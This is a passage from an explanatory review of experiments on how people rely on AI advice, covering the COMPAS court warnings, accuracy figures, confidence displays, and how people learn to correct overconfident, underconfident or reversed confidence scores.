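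In two larger experiments in the same paper, Cohen and colleagues measured how often people replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one. The AI was wrong in four cases out of ten. The researchers tried several kinds of explanation and other supporting information, but people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes with each one.

### A warning ordered by a court

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, only if the scores came with warnings. The warnings are about the tool in general. One is that its maker keeps the scoring method secret.

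Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution on 878 American laypeople with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could check whether the warnings helped participants identify them.

The warnings changed how likely participants thought the defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they felt. They did not change participants' bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. A person's estimate can change without changing her decision. For example, someone who refuses bail only when she puts the risk above 50% will grant it whether she estimates 35% or 25%.

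According to the research network Max Planck Law, Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried several variations of their study and got essentially the same results in each. They rewrote the warnings in plain language and also told people how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. They dropped the step in which participants decided before seeing the prediction. They also included more cases of violent crime.

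Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested a much stronger intervention, which did change behaviour. They gave participants feedback, paid them for finding the truth and added striking graphical warnings. Participants then followed the advice less, but the drop was larger when the advice was closer to the truth. This was worse than a general increase in doubt, which would have reduced the influence of good and bad advice equally.

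Judges might take a warning more seriously than jury-eligible laypeople do, since they have more experience and know that their decisions affect real defendants. But they would have the same difficulty applying it, because a warning about the tool's general limits gives no reason to doubt one defendant's score more than another's.

### Who follows wrong recommendations?

A reviewer who understands machine learning might benefit more from information about a model's performance. To examine this, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, first tested 175 adults on logic, mathematics and machine learning. Participants then had to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. For some questions they saw a real model's recommendation, sometimes with short videos about the model that were either optional or required.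 One video gave the model's accuracy on that kind of image, which ranged from 72% to 93%.

The researchers picked the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants rejected 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But the wrong ones did a lot of damage:

| Questions where the model was wrong | Right answers without seeing the recommendation | Right answers after seeing it |
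|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 22% |
| Crowds | 71% | 35% |

People who had watched the accuracy video followed both correct recommendations and ordinary wrong ones more often. It made no apparent difference whether the video gave a figure nearer 72% or 93%. Similarly, participants in the hotel experiment responded more to the presence of a percentage than to its value. The video evidence is weaker than the hotel experiment's because participants sometimes chose whether to watch, and those who chose to watch may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers.

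The experiment is also a harsh test of reviewers, who could not have known that the researchers had selected so many wrong recommendations. Someone who believed a stated accuracy of 90% had good reason to accept most of the model's recommendations. Participants did respond somewhat to signs of trouble in the pictures. They rejected 41% of the wrong recommendations when a crowd photograph was dark, blurry or damaged, compared with 30% when the photographs looked normal.

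The 19 people who scored high in both mathematics and machine learning were best at resisting wrong recommendations. They did reliably better than three of the other four groups, but still followed many wrong recommendations. Mathematical skill also seemed to help independently of machine learning knowledge. Among people with moderate knowledge of machine learning, those who were strong in mathematics and logic caught more errors when they had to watch all the videos.

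An organisation could not select such people just by asking them how much they knew. Participants who scored low in machine learning were spread almost evenly from "no knowledge" to "expert" when they rated their own knowledge, and more of them chose "expert" than in either of the better-informed groups.

### A warning about one case

Most of these experiments used errors that were hard for a layperson to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) instead used mistakes that people could notice with common sense. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added $350,000 for every bathroom. The model worked well enough for ordinary apartments but was badly wrong for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

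In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw the true price each time, so those with the model could see how well it did. In the main task, their estimates for ordinary apartments were off by an average of $232,000 to $248,000, depending on how the researchers presented the model, while people without a model were off by an average of $331,000.

The advantage reversed for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. People with the model made larger errors on this apartment than people who had never seen the model. Their estimates were more accurate than the model's, so they corrected some of its mistake, but its prediction still raised their estimates. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

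In the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price for a tiny three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. The researchers had expected the formula to help people catch such mistakes, since the $350,000 shown beside "bathrooms" could explain the high price. There was no such difference in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Pricing first may have made them look harder at each apartment's features. The researchers suspect that in the first two experiments the formula drew attention away from the apartment.

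Their fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people. For each odd apartment, half of them saw a message that highlighted its unusual combination of features and described it as a possible outlier. The model overpriced both apartments in the table, so a lower estimate means a better correction.

| Average estimate | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, formula visible | $1.43 million | $1.27 million |
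| 726 square feet, formula hidden | $1.32 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, formula visible | $1.03 million | $0.89 million |
| 350 square feet, formula hidden | $0.92 million | $0.84 million |

The message improved people's estimates, and when it was shown, people who saw the model's formula no longer did detectably worse than people who didn't. Unlike the Wisconsin warnings, the message appeared only with particular cases and gave a reason to doubt the model in those cases. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, it drew attention to evidence that lowers *L*, whereas a general warning can only lower *a*.

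But the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would overprice. An automatic detector of unusual cases would also flag some that the model gets right, and it would miss errors on cases that look ordinary. The experiment doesn't show how often people would reject a correct prediction after a false alarm, or whether they would stop checking cases that had no message.

### Choosing a model

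Defenders of accuracy figures can reply that the figures are mainly useful for deciding whether to use a model at all, and which one. Someone has to make that choice for a court before any judge sees a risk score. The choice applies to all future cases, so the buyer needs an average over many cases. In the hotel experiment, people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. A travel site could conclude from those two figures that it would catch more fake reviews by using the model, but it couldn't use them to find the 13% of reviews that the model misjudges.

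A reviewer who can't recognize the model's errors can use the same comparison to decide whether to follow the model every time. The hotel participants would have scored about 87% instead of 74.6% if they had always followed it.

This is a good argument for publishing accuracy figures, provided that the test cases resemble the buyer's own. But a buyer who plans to keep a human reviewer also needs to know how many of the model's errors that reviewer will catch. For example, model A might be right in 87 of 100 cases and make plausible mistakes, of which reviewers correct only 2 out of 13. Model B might be right in only 80 cases but make mostly obvious mistakes, of which reviewers correct 15 out of 20. If reviewers leave the correct predictions alone, the final answers are right in 89 cases with model A and 95 with model B. To find this out, the buyer would have to test both models with the people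 who will use them.

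## Do people use a confidence score to decide case by case?

Unlike an accuracy figure, a calibrated confidence score gives a reviewer a reason to follow some predictions and overrule others. Researchers have tested whether people use it that way.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an early test in a flight simulator. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 landing approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

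Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The experiment is unusual in this field because its participants were experienced professionals and their performance improved. But a pilot can tell from the way the aircraft flies that a response isn't working, and may have time to change it, while a judge who reads a risk score gets no such signal before ruling.

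### Forty incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) measured how each person's reliance changed with the model's confidence score. They asked 72 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether adults in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each adult, such as age, occupation and marital status. Next to each fact was the number of people out of ten with that attribute who earned more than $50,000. The researchers included these numbers so that laypeople could predict about as well as the model.

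Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw some information from the model, and chose between their answer and the model's. After every case, they learned whether they and the model had been right. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two.

Half of the participants saw a confidence score for each prediction, stated as a frequency, such as the model being correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated. They drew eight cases at random from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so that everyone would see plenty of uncertain predictions. As a result, the model was right in 75% of the cases in the experiment, compared with 84% of ordinary test cases. A calibrated model should be right about 75% of the time when its scores are spread evenly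 between 50% and 100%.

People who saw no scores switched to the model about equally often in all five confidence bands. People who saw scores switched more often as the score rose, and the difference was far too large to be chance (F(4,256) = 15.8). Most of this difference came from predictions scored above 80%, where people who saw scores switched much more often. Between 50% and 80% the two groups behaved similarly, although people who saw scores seemed to switch slightly less when the score was under 60%. Agreement fractions showed the same pattern less strongly. The scores also made people switch more often on average across all cases.

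Probability theory gives a standard for how much switching *should* change with the score. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the model's calibrated score and *h* the person's own chance of being right on that kind of case. If their mistakes are independent, then

Pr(model is right | they disagree) = *c*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *c*)]

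This is more than one half whenever *c* is greater than *h*. The table applies the formula to an imaginary person who is right 65% of the time in every band, because participants working alone were right 65% of the time overall.

| Model's score (middle of the band) | Chance the model is right when they disagree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | Keep own answer |
| 65% | 50% | Either |
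| 75% | 62% | Switch |
| 85% | 75% | Switch |
| 95% | 91% | Switch |

This person should never switch when the score is below 65% and always switch when it is above. Real participants changed their behaviour much more gradually. Unlike the imaginary person, they also did worse on the cases that were hard for the model, and the model was more accurate than they were in every band. This probably explains why the scores made no detectable difference to the accuracy of final answers, even though people who saw them relied on the model more where it was more likely to be right.

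Zhang and colleagues showed half of the participants the model's prediction, while the other half had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it. Separately, half worked with a model that did not use marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and knew that they had this extra information. Switching rose with the confidence score whether or not participants saw the prediction, and having the extra information made no detectable difference to how often they switched.

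Combining these two choices with whether people saw scores produced eight groups of only nine people each. The main result is more reliable than such small groups suggest, because it compares all 36 people who saw scores with all 36 who didn't, and each person judged eight cases in every band. Comparisons between subgroups are much less reliable. For instance, scores may well work better when people can see the prediction, but an experiment this small could easily have missed that difference. Among people who saw the predictions, only disagreements counted towards the switch fraction, and these were rare where the model was most confident.

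A follow-up experiment replaced the scores with explanations, in the form of bar charts showing how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. People who saw the charts switched about equally often in every band, like people who had seen only the prediction. The researchers had thought that people might recognise an uncertain prediction from a chart in which no fact stood out.

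Zhang and colleagues showed these explanatory charts to only nine people, whom they compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment. The people who saw charts switched significantly less often than those who had seen scores, so the charts encouraged reliance less than scores did. It is unclear whether the charts helped at all, because nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

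### A generally confident model

Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment seems to contradict this result. Besides stated and observed accuracy, they varied how high the model's confidence scores were overall. About half the participants saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. They compared people who saw identical yes-or-no predictions, so that only the scores differed.

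After each date, participants also estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be right, which let the researchers compare their beliefs with their behaviour. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher each measure was among people who saw the more confident model.

| Measure | First block, model 55% accurate | First block, model 95% accurate | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|
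| Belief that predictions are right | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.12 (could be chance) | 0.16 (could be chance) | No detectable effect |
| Switch fraction | 0.15 (could be chance) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Self-reported trust | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

People believed a confident model more but did not reliably follow it more. In the second block, their behaviour depended mostly on the model's observed accuracy. That block had about 600 people on each side of the confidence comparison, enough to detect an effect as small as that of stated accuracy (0.19 standard deviations), so any effect of general confidence on switching by then was probably very small.

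The results from the first block are less clear. Among people with the 55% model, higher confidence raised the switch fraction by 0.15 standard deviations and higher stated accuracy raised it by 0.17. Rechkemmer and Yin treat only the effect of stated accuracy as reliable, because its 95% confidence interval just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.34), while the interval for the effect of confidence just includes it (−0.01 to 0.31). These estimates are too close to show that stated accuracy mattered more than confidence to these people before the feedback.

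It is still odd that beliefs changed so much more than behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people switch only when their belief in a prediction passes some threshold. If so, high confidence scores could raise many people's belief in a prediction without making them switch. In the first block with the 55% model, people who saw high scores rated the predictions only 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than the other group did, although the scores shown to the two groups would differ by about 25 points on average if they were spread evenly over their ranges.

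They also suggest that people used the score as a convenient starting point for their estimate, since participants saw a number between 0 and 1 shortly before having to give one themselves. The effects of stated accuracy support this idea. In the same groups, a higher stated accuracy raised belief by only 2.7 points but affected switching about as much as higher confidence did. If belief alone determined switching, confidence should have affected switching more. Part of the 7.2 points therefore probably came from participants basing their estimate on the number they had just seen.

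### Why both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence score between cases for the same person, so they measured whether reliance changed with the score from case to case. Rechkemmer and Yin gave some people a generally confident model and others a generally unconfident one, then compared each person's average reliance over twenty cases. A person can respond to differences between scores without relying more overall on a model whose scores are all high.

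In the invented example below, Persons C and D both compare each score with the scores they usually see. When the score is average for their model, they switch in 40% of disagreements. Each point above that average raises this rate by one percentage point.

| | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score | Average switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person C, scores of 55%, 65% and 75% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
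| Person D, scores of 85%, 90% and 95% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 40% |

Each person switches more often when the score is higher, although an experimenter who compared only the averages in the last column would find that confidence had no effect. But Person C follows a 75% score more often than Person D follows an 85% score, which makes little sense if both models are calibrated.

The example depends on the assumption that people judge scores relative to one another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching increased most when the confidence score was above 80%, the same threshold Rechkemmer and Yin used to separate their confident model from their unconfident one. If people responded to the same score in the same way in both experiments, those with the confident model should have switched much more often. Something must have weakened their response, and relative judgment is only one possible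 explanation.

Rechkemmer and Yin think that accuracy figures may have made people rely less on the confidence scores, because people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. Zhang and colleagues' participants showed no sign of this, although they too learned how accurate the model was, first from a summary of the last ten practice cases and then from the result of every case. But those results also let them discover that high-scoring predictions were right more often. The speed-dating participants never learned which individual predictions were right, so they could not check whether the scores were informative.

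The scores would also have been less useful to them. Across the forty dates, only one of the four models had scores that clearly correlated with whether its predictions were right (0.64). The other three correlations were between 0.18 and 0.28 and could have been due to chance. The confident and unconfident versions made the same predictions, so their scores could not both have been calibrated.

The studies also described the model's confidence in different words. Zhang and colleagues stated how often the model was correct on similar people, while Rechkemmer and Yin stated what chance the model "believes" its prediction has of being correct. People might reasonably give more weight to a track record than to the model's own estimate. Researchers would have to vary the differences between the studies separately to find out how much each one matters. They could also check individual cases in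 the speed-dating groups to see whether a person who ignored the model's general level of confidence still switched more at 0.78 than at 0.52.

An older experiment, Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), also varied the score between cases for the same person. It showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether they contained an enemy target. A detection aid displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present, and these numbers matched how often targets appeared. When the images were clear, the students reported a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of trials respectively.

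The students plainly used the scores, but as the scores rose they also reported more targets that weren't there. Their false alarm rate, the share of target-free images in which they reported a target, rose from 26% at the lowest score to 63% at the highest. Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback of showing confidence, but some increase is reasonable. A student who learned nothing from the image should answer "target" every time the score is 75%. She would be right in three trials out of four, although she would raise a false alarm on every image without a target.

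The students' mistake was to follow the scores too loosely. Their averages imply that they were right in about 70% of trials at both the 25% and the 75% score. They would have been right in 75% if they had ignored the images and always chosen the answer the score favoured. Instead, they reported targets at rates close to the scores, a habit known as *probability matching*. On a yes-or-no question with nothing else to go on, following a 75% score three times out of four gives the right answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

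The aid's reputation also affected the students' decisions. When the images were poor and the score was 75%, students who had read that the aid was highly advanced reported a target in 85% of trials, compared with 74% for those who had read that it was obsolete. When the score was 25%, the description made no reliable difference. Rechkemmer and Yin found a similar pattern in people's beliefs, which rose more with the model's confidence when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) proposes that confidence acts as a tiebreaker for people who already think a model is accurate.

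A score may have the least effect when people have nothing to compare it with. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers paired with both right and wrong answers. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is small, given that one version of the display showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so people weren't much better at judging the answers themselves. People might respond more strongly to a sign of confidence if they had to act on an answer instead of just rating it.

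### Numbers, words and traffic lights

A designer who wants people to use confidence case by case must also decide how to show it. *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) compared numerical measures of a classification algorithm's certainty, verbal explanations like those a language model might write, and a combination of the two. The 441 participants were non-experts who had the algorithm's help on highly uncertain tasks.

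Numerical confidence scores and verbal explanations both improved decisions overall. Scores helped people notice uncertainty and errors, although people followed the advice much less often than its stated certainty justified. Explanations made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. Showing both increased reliance further and made blind trust worse, so adding a fluent explanation to a score may reduce the caution that the score encourages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because an explanation gives reasons as well as a degree of certainty. A bare phrase such as "fairly sure" might affect reliance quite differently.

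Language that expresses doubt can lower average reliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's response, but no more accurate. This would be expected if people treated a hedge as a general warning.

Short verbal labels can lead people to decide case by case whether to rely on a model. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people saw an AI system's answers to logic puzzles labelled as high, medium or low confidence. They accepted advice more readily when the label was high, even when the researchers had made it misleading. The researchers chose labels because people disagree about what percentages mean. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. But with labels, the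 designer has to choose the cut-off for everyone, and readers can't distinguish a 76% prediction from a 94% one.

A small experiment on customer service shows how much those cut-offs can matter. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customers' emails from eight templates. An AI system ranked the templates and showed its confidence in each one, either as a decimal or as a traffic light. Participants read that its first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the system's first choice was wrong and its second was right.

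| The system's two mistakes | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply 0.50 (yellow), right reply 0.24 (red) | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Wrong reply 0.57 (yellow), right reply 0.43 (yellow) | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The colours seem to have steered people away from the right reply when it was red. When both replies were yellow, people had to read them to decide, and they did better than people who saw scores of 0.57 and 0.43. If this is right, a coarse display can help when it hides a small difference between two scores and do harm when it exaggerates a larger one.

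The evidence for it is weak. The results come from two emails, which everyone saw in the same order, and one may have been harder than the other. The two groups also differed on a third email, and Markus and colleagues could not explain that difference. They compared the groups on nine emails, and none of the three differences would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons. The experiment also had no group without a confidence display, so it can't show whether decimals or traffic lights are better than no display.

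*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support and found that people who saw the AI's confidence levels came to follow its suggestions more when they were right and less when they were wrong. Detailed explanations did not have this effect, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' much smaller comparison of scores and charts.

People may also misunderstand what a confidence percentage means. Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users about designs for showing confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked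 its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

These interpretations call for different behaviour. Someone who reads 85% as a probability should expect most such answers to be entirely right and a few to be wrong. If she thinks 85% of the text is right, she should look for a mistake in every answer. If she thinks the system has already done the checking, she may not look at all. The interviewees preferred percentages, but in the large experiment a percentage produced the lowest initial trust of any display, slightly below a plain label of high or low confidence.

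Zhang and colleagues' wording avoids some of this confusion, because "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar cases is hard to read as a share of the text. It works better for a task with one definite answer than for a chatbot's reply, which may contain a dozen separate claims. Markus and colleagues reviewed earlier research and judged the evidence inconclusive on whether frequencies generally work better than percentages.

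## What happens when the confidence score is misleading?

Not all confidence scores are calibrated. *Overconfident* scores are higher than the share of predictions that turn out right, *underconfident* scores are lower, and *reversed* scores are highest where the model is most often wrong. This invented example shows what each kind of score might look like for the same predictions.

| Share of predictions that are right | Overconfident score | Underconfident score | Reversed score |
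|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 45% | 90% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% | 60% |

A reviewer could correct any of these scores without losing information, but she would first have to notice that they were distorted and know how. Overconfident and underconfident scores still rank the predictions correctly, so she would only have to change the score above which she trusts the model. With reversed scores, she would have to trust the model more when its score is low.

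### Ten points too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested fairly small distortions in confidence scores. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered before and after seeing an AI system's answer and confidence score. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

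After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident system and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified it correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options. Most thought the scores were about right. They had little chance of noticing the problem because they never learned which answers were correct.

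In a second experiment, 126 new people had that chance. Before practice, they read which kind of system they had and what the term meant. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the system's accuracy and their own. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated system then described it correctly. In both experiments, participants went on to judge 30 more photographs without feedback.

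| Average score | Adopted advice, not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Adopted advice, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Both distortions lowered accuracy by roughly five points among people who were not told about them. Overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice, which Li and colleagues call "misuse", and the misuse rate rose from 28% to 41%. Underconfident scores led people to reject more right advice, or "disuse", and that rate rose from 73% to 83%. These rates can't simply be the share of wrong advice accepted and the share of right advice rejected, because the lower figures would then mean that people rejected almost three-quarters of all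 advice, when they adopted 57% of it. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Accuracy figures may explain why the effect on adoption was large here, while Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's general level of confidence hardly affected reliance. Their participants also had accuracy figures, but in the first photograph experiment the confidence scores were the only information people received about the system's quality.

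Telling people about the distortion did not fix the problem. The system was equally accurate in all three groups, so people who corrected properly for its scores should have adopted its advice about equally often. Those with the overconfident system went from adopting too much advice to adopting too little. Those with the underconfident system had read that such a system might be right 90% of the time when it was 70% confident, which is a reason to follow it more, but their adoption rate did not detectably rise.

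Lower trust may explain this, since people who learned that the scores were miscalibrated also trusted the system's answers less, although its accuracy had not changed. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge software by social rules, so they see overconfidence as arrogant and a lack of confidence as a sign of low skill. The word "unconfident" may also have reduced trust because it sounds like a defect. Participants received the description and the feedback together, so it's unclear which of them reduced trust.

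### A few confident mistakes

A model may also give reliable confidence scores most of the time and then make several mistakes with high confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with an AI system's answers and confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and immediately learned the outcome. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

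On ordinary questions, the system was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only ordinary questions. A second group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the system got wrong with confidence scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. After those five mistakes, the second group bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the first group. They were also worse at judging whether the system's answers were right (78% of their judgments were correct, compared with 89%).

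A third group saw five correct answers with confidence scores of only 10% to 40%. Their bets also fell, but by less. Both kinds of miscalibration reduced later winnings, from 5.2 cents a question to 4.2 after the low-confidence correct answers and 4.0 after the high-confidence mistakes.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Judgments right after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 onwards |
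|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after one mistake could be due to chance, but the drop after three was clear. By the end, people who had seen five mistakes judged almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. They seem to have regained their ability to read the scores but remained less confident in that ability.

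Some of this caution was reasonable. On ordinary questions, a score between 70% and 85% always meant a right answer. But by question 15, the average person who saw five confident mistakes would have seen about 2.6 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones in that range, so answers with those scores were right only about half the time. By question 60, that person would have seen about 14 right and 2.5 wrong, or 85% right. Someone who gave every case equal weight should still have been less sure than a person who had seen no such mistakes.

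To win as much as possible on average, though, people should have bet all ten cents on any judgment more likely to be right than wrong, even when they were less sure, because a bet won or lost the same amount. Caution when unsure might be wise in a hospital, where a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

Confident mistakes on one type of question also reduced people's trust in answers to another. In a version of the experiment that mixed trivia with mathematics, Dhuliawala and colleagues put the mistakes in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, where the scores had never misled people.

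### Learning a fixed distortion

The scores in the betting game misled people briefly and then became informative again. A constant distortion should be easier to learn. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials in about nine minutes.

On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI system's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was. But every colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI was counted as right half the time, and its confidence score was the only clue to when.

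Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four kinds of confidence score. The table shows typical scores for each kind, calculated from the study's distributions, and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Believe above 50% | 62% | 86% |
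| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Believe above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Believe above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Believe below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the best rule would have been right about 97% of the time with any of the four types of score. People shown overconfident or underconfident scores ended up as accurate as those shown standard scores, so they had almost completely overcome the distortion. At first, people shown overconfident scores believed 62% of the AI's wrong claims. By the last ten trials, they believed only 19% of its wrong claims and accepted 92% of its correct ones.

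Participants had to learn to use even the standard scores. A person who simply went by whether the score was above 50% would have been right about 97% of the time from the start, but participants began at 62%. They may have been trying to judge the dots themselves, or they may have doubted that the score meant much. The standard scores were also not strictly calibrated. Based on the distributions, the AI was right about 96% of the time when the displayed score was 60%, and about 4% of the time when it was 40%. This made the scores much more useful than they looked, and more useful than a typical model's by a wide margin.

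Reversed scores were harder to learn to use. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they got 60% or less of the last twenty trials right. Non-learners made up 44% of people with reversed scores and under 15% of each of the other groups. The true share who failed to learn may be somewhat higher, since a person who guessed on every trial would have a 13% chance of getting more than 60% right.

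### How one mistake changes what a score means

Li and Steyvers used a mathematical model to explain how people learned. It converts probabilities to *log-odds*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has a logit of zero, higher probabilities have positive logits, and lower ones have negative logits. If the AI shows confidence *c*, the person believes it has a probability *v* of being right:

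logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*c*)

Here *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief at every score, and *w* is sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Someone who ignores them has *w* = 0, and someone who has learned that the scores are reversed has a negative *w*.

After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with their belief. The difference is the *prediction error*, *g* − *v*. Both parameters then change in proportion to it:

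- new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)
- new *w* = *w* + *α* × (*g* − *v*) × logit(*c*)

The learning rate *α* sets the size of the change. The full model gives each person separate rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong predictions.

Li and Steyvers estimated that people began on average with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose such a person sees a score of 90%, whose logit is 2.20. Then logit(*v*) = 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so they think the AI has an 89% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both parameters, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34. The next time they see a score of 90%, logit(*v*) is only 1.18, and they think the AI has a 76% chance of being right.

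The table shows how this and two other outcomes would change the same person's beliefs.

| Score shown next | Belief at the start | After a wrong prediction at 90% | After a right prediction at 90% | After a right prediction at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 27% | 46% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

One confident mistake lowers a person's belief in a 90% score by 13 points, while one confident success raises it by only about one point because the person expected it. It would take about five correct predictions at 90% to restore the belief lost after one mistake.

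The mistake also makes the person trust predictions with *low* scores more, because confidence now seems less closely tied to accuracy. A correct prediction at 10% confidence has a similar but smaller effect on *w*. This fits the betting game, where both kinds of surprise made people less willing to bet on their judgments, and confident mistakes had the larger effect. It doesn't fully explain why bets stayed low, since 45 ordinary questions should have been enough for people to relearn most of what the scores meant. Perhaps they expected another run of mistakes.

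By trial 50, *w* had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with overconfident scores and risen to 2.5 with underconfident ones. These averages imply that people believed the overconfident AI when its score was above roughly 66%, and the underconfident AI when its score was above roughly 29%. Both cut-offs are near the best ones, but people had not quite corrected for the whole distortion.

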